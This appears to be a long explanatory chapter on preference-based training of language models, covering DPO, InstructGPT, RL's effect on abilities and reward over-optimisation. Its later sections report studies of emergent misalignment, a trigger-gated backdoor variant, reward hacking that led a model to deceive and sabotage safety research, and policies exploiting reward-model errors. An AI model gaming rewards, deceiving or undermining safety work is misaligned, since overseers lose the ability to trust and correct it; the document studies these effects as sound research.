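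On-policy training still needs about C comparisons in its first round because it also starts with the reference model's answers, so a poor starting model remains a handicap. The proof covers a simplified policy in which training only adjusts the weights on fixed features, much as in lazy training. It also assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Kim and colleagues also tested the idea on real models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both versions of DPO and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for the length of the answers.

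| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Fixed dataset, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy, round 3 | 45.4% |

In a separate test of a smaller model on summaries, training on a fixed dataset stopped helping after the first pass and then made the model slightly worse, while on-policy training kept improving it over five rounds. This advantage may come partly from having more labels, because the on-policy model got five sets of labelled answers while the other model saw one set five times. A reward model supplied these labels instantly. Human raters would have to be available for every round, which is the main reason developers use fixed datasets.

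Training in rounds also requires choosing a reference model for each round. If each round starts from the previous round's policy and uses it as the new reference, the reweighting compounds. In the example with b = 1, a second round would multiply the probabilities by exp(reward) again and produce the b = 0.5 row of the table. After ten rounds, answer C would have a probability of over 99.9%. Kim and colleagues found a hint of this compounding in REBEL, a method that updates its reference this way. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Their corrected version kept improving, to 44.1%, although differences this small could be partly chance.

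### InstructGPT

The demonstration that made this kind of training standard for chatbots was InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with GPT-3, a pretrained model, and trained it in three steps:

1. Labellers wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
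2. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion weights on the resulting comparisons.
3. PPO trained the policy against the reward model on about 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody had to write or rate anything.

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights this way, all against the same reward model.

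Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the largest GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many weights. Ouyang and colleagues measured this by how often each model's answers beat those of a third model, a 175-billion-weight GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the example answers. When raters compared the two largest models directly, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples that helped it follow instructions.

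Part of this improvement came from the example answers. The comparisons and reinforcement learning added a good deal more, since InstructGPT's answers beat those of the model trained only on example answers 73% of the time. All of this training took little computation, and the reinforcement learning of the largest model used less than 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining had needed.

These results measure the preferences of a small group of contractors, mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. A second group, who had contributed no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model hadn't merely adapted to the labellers who trained it. The test prompts gave InstructGPT an advantage because customers had written them for earlier versions of it, but the results were similar when Ouyang and colleagues used prompts written for GPT-3.

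Some flaws in the answers probably came from the ratings. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

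InstructGPT also became worse at some tasks. The table shows how the largest models scored with no worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | GPT-3 | Example answers only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
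| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Reinforcement learning wasn't to blame for all the losses. The model trained only on example answers had already lost most of the points on DROP, while the drop in translation appeared mainly with PPO. (This is only a rough way to separate the stages, because PPO started from a slightly different fine-tuned model.)

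To limit the damage, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning, with eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy sampled. The last column shows the results for this version, which they called InstructGPT. It recovered most of the losses except on DROP, and raters liked its answers about as much as before.

A stronger KL penalty didn't work nearly as well. In tests with the smallest model, raising b to 2, a hundred times its usual value, didn't restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the penalty measures drift only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, and customers rarely sent prompts like those in SQuAD. The penalty was still useful, because raters gave lower scores to models trained without it. The best values of b were around 0.01 to 0.02.

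### An open recipe from 2025

Developers now often combine several of these methods. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights of its OLMo models after each stage of training, so anyone can see the order. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which uses these models, lists the stages of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 Instruct:

1. a pretrained base model from October 2025
2. supervised fine-tuning
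3. DPO
4. a last stage that produces the finished model.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which automatic checks provide much of the reward. The names of the published OLMo 2 models with 1 billion weights identify this stage. The recipe uses comparisons between answers at the DPO stage, which doesn't need a reward model.

Earlier open models often stopped sooner. Zephyr, from 2023, went from supervised fine-tuning to DPO and no further.

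## What training on human feedback changes in a model

Reinforcement learning improved InstructGPT a great deal with very little computation. Pretraining may have already produced most of the necessary abilities, and the later stages may have only made the model use them. Or those stages may also be able to teach a model to do things it couldn't do before, even though the ideal policy only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give.

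### The case for selection

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for the later training. The researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and used no human ratings.

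Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. But only 13 of LIMA's thousand training examples had prompts with harmful content, and it responded safely to just 6 of 10 malicious test prompts.

Crowdworkers' preferences also depend on style, which is what the hypothesis expects a model to learn quickly. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) used standard tests with objective scoring instead. The fine-tuned models kept improving with more examples, following a power law, and the right training also made them much better at using new knowledge. The paper calls the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

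*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama-2-chat, a model trained on examples and human feedback, with its base model. Llama-2-chat answered 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, the base model was given the same prompt and the answer so far, and ranked the possible next tokens. The token Llama-2-chat had chosen was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The rest were mostly words like "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while the factual content was mostly in tokens that the base model also ranked first.

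These percentages can make the change look smaller than it is. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would be outside the base model's top three, and each changes the text the model continues from, so an early "cannot" can turn an answer that would have given instructions into a refusal.

A second experiment by Lin and colleagues supports selection more directly, because it changed no weights. They put a system prompt and three examples of well-styled answers before each question. In their evaluation, strong base models given this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat. The base models must therefore already have been able to give such answers.

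*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that makes a given model perform well on a task. A pretrained model can already perform well, but the program may have to be megabytes or even gigabytes long. Post-training reduces this to less than a kilobyte.

### The dispute over new abilities

Most research on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities uses verifiable rewards, such as those based on checking an answer against the known solution to a maths problem, because correctness is then easy to measure. Training on human feedback uses the same algorithms, including PPO and GRPO.

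The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In the following example, with invented numbers, training makes one problem easy and another impossible.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, problem 1 | 2% | 90% |
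| Chance per attempt, problem 2 | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 2% | 45% |
| pass@128 | 92% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models. In maths, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did far better with one attempt at each problem, but worse with 128. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

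The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain its correct answers. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but adds no new ones. Distillation, which is fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, did raise pass@k well above the base model's.

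Most of the gain from reinforcement learning can come from changing a few tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-weight model on 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but inserted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its pass@1 to 13.2%.

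Training that only selects among a model's existing methods can still teach it when to use each one. In *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), a small model learned to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forwards or backwards, and initially chose between the two methods at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy on harder puzzles rose above 95%. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at 50–60%, and none developed the other method.

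Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. They tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. (A problem with a 0.5% chance per attempt goes unsolved in 256 attempts 28% of the time, so a few such gains could be luck.)

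They blame the losses on the choice of training problems. Training typically samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the chance of success per attempt is probably near 1/8, so 256 attempts are almost certain to include a correct answer. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still narrows the range of answers. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training data, pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

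*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a new ability. The researchers invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old computer game, so its programs can't have appeared in the pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-weight model failed in all 128 attempts. Training that rewarded only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because every answer scored zero and GRPO had no differences in score to learn from.

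The researchers therefore started by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed, and only later required programs to pass every test. For about 450 further steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its accuracy then rose sharply, reaching 100% on held-out puzzles of the same family. In other tests, trained models coped with harder versions of familiar problems and with new combinations of skills, but rarely with problems that needed a different kind of approach.

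Partial credit works because an ability can consist of many smaller ones. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 60% of the time. It then succeeds in about 0.6% of attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, it succeeds in about 60%. This could count as a new ability or as more reliable use of ten old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it is a new ability because training assembles simple skills into long solutions that the base model didn't produce.

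The evidence on combining skills is mixed. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and the models then solved larger puzzles with unfamiliar structures. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two maths skills separately usually failed when a problem required both.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning didn't raise pass@128 on problems in that range. When they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally,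 pass@128 rose on those and on problems with 15 to 20. The setting of a problem's story also had to be somewhat familiar. Reinforcement learning could build on a setting used in 1% of the pretraining data, but 0.1% was too little.

This would explain why results on standard maths problems suggest that training selects among existing abilities, while results on unfamiliar tasks suggest that it adds new ones. For example, in *KARL* (2026), trained search agents did better in two attempts than the base model did in sixteen, though Yue and colleagues allowed hundreds of attempts. In *AuXSpec* (2026), the task was to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts each, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that its fine-tuned starting model never solved, and the starting model solved only one that the trained model never did.

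None of these experiments used human ratings. A rater can pick the better of two poor answers, so ratings could in principle work like partial credit and lead a model towards answers it never gave at first. But the evidence from chatbots, mostly on ordinary questions, suggests that ratings mainly teach a model to favour some of the answers it already gave.

### Changes in the weights

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training on comparisons or rewards. This training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6–15% for supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread across almost all layers. When two runs differed only in their random seed, the sets of weights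 they changed overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance.

In two experiments, the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the first training run and did at least as well on average. Neither the KL penalty nor a limit on the size of the gradient explained much of the effect. The main cause seemed to be that the models trained on answers close to those they would have written anyway.

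Some of the weights counted as unchanged may have moved slightly during training. The count ignored differences of up to 0.00001, and the models store their weights in a 16-bit format. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in that format are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding can erase a small change completely. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing than the exact percentages.

Small changes to a model can have large effects on its behaviour. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium, a small language model, less toxic. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic text, then looked for hidden units whose output weights pointed in the same direction as the probe's weights. When active, these units made insults and swear words more likely.

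After DPO, the average toxicity of the model's answers to provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on an automated scale. The model's weights hardly changed, including the output weights of the toxic units. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Many tiny changes together shifted the activations so that the toxic units were less active.

For example, suppose a unit that promotes toxic words has input weights of (1, 1) and receives the activations (0.6, −0.2). Its input is 0.4, so it is active. If earlier layers shift the activations to (0.3, −0.4), the input becomes −0.1 and a ReLU turns the unit off. The unit could still promote toxic words if something else activated it.

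Lee and colleagues did that, and the model became toxic again. This may help explain why jailbreaks work, since a model can keep an unwanted ability that its training only bypasses. The experiment doesn't prove that larger models work the same way, and its toxic examples were artificial.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Both methods can improve a model's performance on the task it trains on, but their results can differ greatly when the task changes. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a Llama model with 11 billion weights on two tasks. In a card game, it had to combine four cards to make 24, with the jack, queen and king each counting as 10. In a navigation task, it had to follow a route using compass directions. They then changed the rules so that the jack, queen and king counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the directions became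 "left" and "right". The table shows accuracy in per cent under the new rules for the text versions of both tasks.

| | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation, per step | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

All the example answers followed one rule, so the model could match them while ignoring what the prompt said about the rules. Image classifiers learn similar shortcuts. But the reinforcement learning also used only one rule, so the lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning also couldn't replace fine-tuning entirely, because it worked only after some fine-tuning had taught the model to produce answers in the right format.

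Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning did less damage to a model's other abilities than supervised fine-tuning when both reached the same accuracy on a new task. The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small artificial task and 71% in language models.

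Reinforcement learning tends to move a model less far from its original behaviour than imitation does, because it reinforces correct answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5 and two correct ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Reinforcement learning could eliminate the mistakes by raising the correct answers to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original model. If every training example uses the rarer correct answer, imitation pushes that answer's probability towards 1 and the divergence towards 1.61, without making the model any more accurate than reinforcement learning would.

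How much a model forgets depends more on how far training shifts its outputs than on the training method. In the artificial task, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the model's existing outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning can still weaken a model's abilities, as InstructGPT's lower test scores after PPO showed.

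### Less variety

A model can stay close to the old one and still lose some of its variety. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The feedback made models better at handling unfamiliar inputs, but it also made their answers to the same prompt much more alike.

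Sampling causes some of this. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.4, one correct answer with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. But the model samples the first correct answer twice as often, so the average push on its score is 0.16, against 0.08 for the second, and the gap between them widens with every step.

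Raters may add to the problem. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer text that feels familiar, and that such text is also more probable according to a pretrained model. They write the reward as

quality + α × ln π_ref(y|x),

where α is the strength of this preference. With a KL penalty of b, the ideal policy then raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/b, before taking quality into account. Three equally good answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would keep those probabilities if α were 0. If α equals b, they move to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. If α is five times b, the most familiar answer gets 95%.

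To test for such a preference, the researchers used existing ratings of pairs of equally correct answers. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. This supports the theory, although probable text may also be clearer or better written in ways that a correctness score doesn't measure.

Much of a model's variety remains after training. Asking a chatbot for five jokes with their probabilities, instead of one joke, produces more varied answers. In creative writing, this kind of prompt made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* also shows, on competition problems, that a model can gain accuracy without losing so much variety. The trained model produced only 3.2 distinct openings per 16 solutions, compared with 15.6 for the base model. When the base model wrote the solutions but took just 4% of the tokens from the trained model, it solved 67.5% of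 the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

### Effects outside the training cases

Feedback covers a limited range of situations, and a model can apply the wrong lesson in others. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

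"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward didn't favour either goal. Unlike a classifier that makes mistakes on new images, the agents remained competent but pursued a goal the designers hadn't wanted. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. The reward came from the game, but human ratings can leave the same ambiguity.

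Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did.

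The same kind of training had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the implied intention behind the answers seems to matter, not just the code. In another version, the code in the examples was insecure only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The model then gave hostile answers only when the trigger was present, so a test without it would have missed the problem.

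In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion weights.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. The most influential one was associated with morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Increasing its activity made a normal model misaligned, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, training strengthens an existing character who gives bad advice more easily than it teaches the model to give bad advice on only one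 topic. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

The OpenAI researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers. Developers can also reward bad behaviour by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared.

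## When more training against the reward makes answers worse

A reward model can be right about almost every answer and still be a bad target for training. Suppose it scores 99% of a policy's answers correctly, on a scale from 0 to 3, but scores the other 1%, which are worthless, at 10. It would pick the better answer in about 98% of random comparisons, far more than real reward models do. But with best-of-N selection, the user gets a worthless answer whenever the N samples include one. This happens 15% of the time with 16 samples, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, including those scored highly by mistake.

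Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Errors in the score don't always lead to it. If an answer's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, the answers improve half as much as the score does, but they never get worse.

Quality falls only if the errors are more extreme than that or grow during training. They often grow, because the policy moves towards answers unlike any the raters saw. If raters preferred 300-word answers to 100-word ones in every comparison, a reward model may also score a 3,000-word answer above a 300-word one. A policy can also learn to agree with the user too much in this way.

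### Over-optimised summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers trained several policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had labellers compare the results with summaries written by people. The summaries improved with a little training, but labellers liked them less and less with more of it. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

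A heavily trained policy summarised a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent also contained "stubbornly" and three question marks, and ended with pleas for help. They still conveyed the gist of each post.

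The project's tests of its reward models suggest a source for the begging. The researchers took good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model with 1.3 billion weights scored the altered summary higher than the original about two thirds of the time, while one with 6.7 billion weights did so a quarter of the time.

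The larger reward model also agreed with labellers less often on the trained policy's summaries (62.3%) than on summaries from the fine-tuned model that the policy started from (69.7%). But labellers' agreement with each other fell even more, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so the policy's summaries may have been harder to compare.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, InstructGPT's reward model with 6 billion weights, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised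 a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the policy's answers.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score closely followed

- d × (a − c × d) for best-of-N
- d × (a − c × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The score starts at 0, a describes the initial gain, and c describes how quickly over-optimisation sets in. Both a and c depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the curve can be written in terms of the number of samples, N. The table uses a = 1 and c = 0.2.

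| d | KL divergence | Samples per prompt (N) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3.16 | 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5. In this example, nobody could generate enough samples to lose the whole gain through best-of-N. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, since each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, its curve peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and reaches zero at d = 7.4. (The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

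Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using only data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

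Larger proxy models had a smaller c, which moves the peak to a larger d and makes it higher. In the best-of-N example, halving c to 0.1 would move the peak to d = 5 and double its score to 2.5. For reinforcement learning, a was about the same for proxy models of all sizes.

More comparisons also helped, but the researchers found no simple formula for how a and c depend on the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxies did hardly better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help at all, while using 8,000 different ones helped considerably.

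The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion weights started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A gold model's scores can't show whether people would like the answers. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 described a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge answer, which most people would presumably prefer.

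The gold model also scores answers consistently and, unlike a human rater, is not affected by fatigue. It belongs to the same family of models as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors, which would hide part of the problem. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for more capable policies.

### The value of more comparisons

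Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing formula with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion weights, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then found the N at which best-of-N reached its highest gold score.

They also derived an upper limit on the gain from a simplified model, in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

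gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, the limit with 30,000 comparisons levels off at 3.6σ when K reaches 6.4. With 300,000 comparisons, it levels off at 4.2σ when K reaches 8.7. Ten times as much data therefore raises both figures only slightly. Increasing K beyond this point gains nothing in this model, and with a real reward model it risks over-optimisation.

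In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M), as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. But ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact shape of the curve. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues haven't tested it with human preferences or by training a policy.

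### The same hump without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to write summaries. They varied the strength of the KL penalty and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

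For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With a weak penalty, most models performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no sign of over-optimisation when trained with IPO.

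The cause is the weakness described earlier, that the DPO loss can fall while probability moves to answers that raters never compared. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where one rater prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally far from their reference probabilities. If their reference probabilities are equal, giving each answer a probability of 0.5 minimizes the loss, but so does giving almost all the probability to the third answer, which no rater compared with anything. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved a lot of probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

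Correcting for length, which models often exploit, changed the curves but didn't prevent over-optimisation. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes curves that rise and then fall as common for methods of this kind. Its variant of DPO, which adjusts the KL penalty, reached a higher peak than the original.

### The KL penalty and extreme errors

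The KL penalty is the standard defence, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it worked only as a form of early stopping. Policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score when they had moved equally far from the initial policy, but those trained with it stopped sooner. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows mathematically that a KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. A policy that gives an answer with an error of 1,000 one time in a thousand can raise its average reward by 1. The KL divergence this requires depends on how often the reference model already gives such answers. In the table, the reference model's probability of giving one is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case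 and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case, where t is the size of the error.

| Size of the error | How often the policy exploits it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 |

When the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same gain in average reward with less and less KL divergence by exploiting larger and larger errors, so the KL penalty hardly discourages it from doing so. Its average reward can become arbitrarily high while its answers are no better than the reference model's. If the errors are light-tailed, exploiting larger ones doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed. If they are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy's true quality rise without limit.

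Kwa and colleagues then checked some open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

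That is reassuring about this failure, but the guarantee against over-optimisation also requires errors to be unrelated to quality, and they usually aren't. For example, excessive length can make an answer worse and also raise its score. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, although a policy could still exploit errors below the cap.

### Ensembles, fresh comparisons and early stopping

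Developers can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and use a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. Suppose each of five models wrongly gives a high score to 1% of answers. If their mistakes are independent, all five will overrate only one answer in 10 billion, but if they all make the same mistakes, they will all overrate the same 1% of answers, which is no improvement over using one model.

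*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models with a gold model and found them effective, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. But models trained on the same data are likely to share some errors, such as a preference for longer answers learned from the raters. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of their paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

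Fresh comparisons address shared errors more directly, as long as raters can recognise them. If the policy has started to put pleas for help in every summary, raters can reject those summaries, and a reward model trained on their choices will give such pleas lower scores. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate that dividing the same distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add c × d × ln k to the final gold score. In the example with c = 0.5, the gold score had dropped to zero at d = 7.4, and four rounds would raise it to 5.1.

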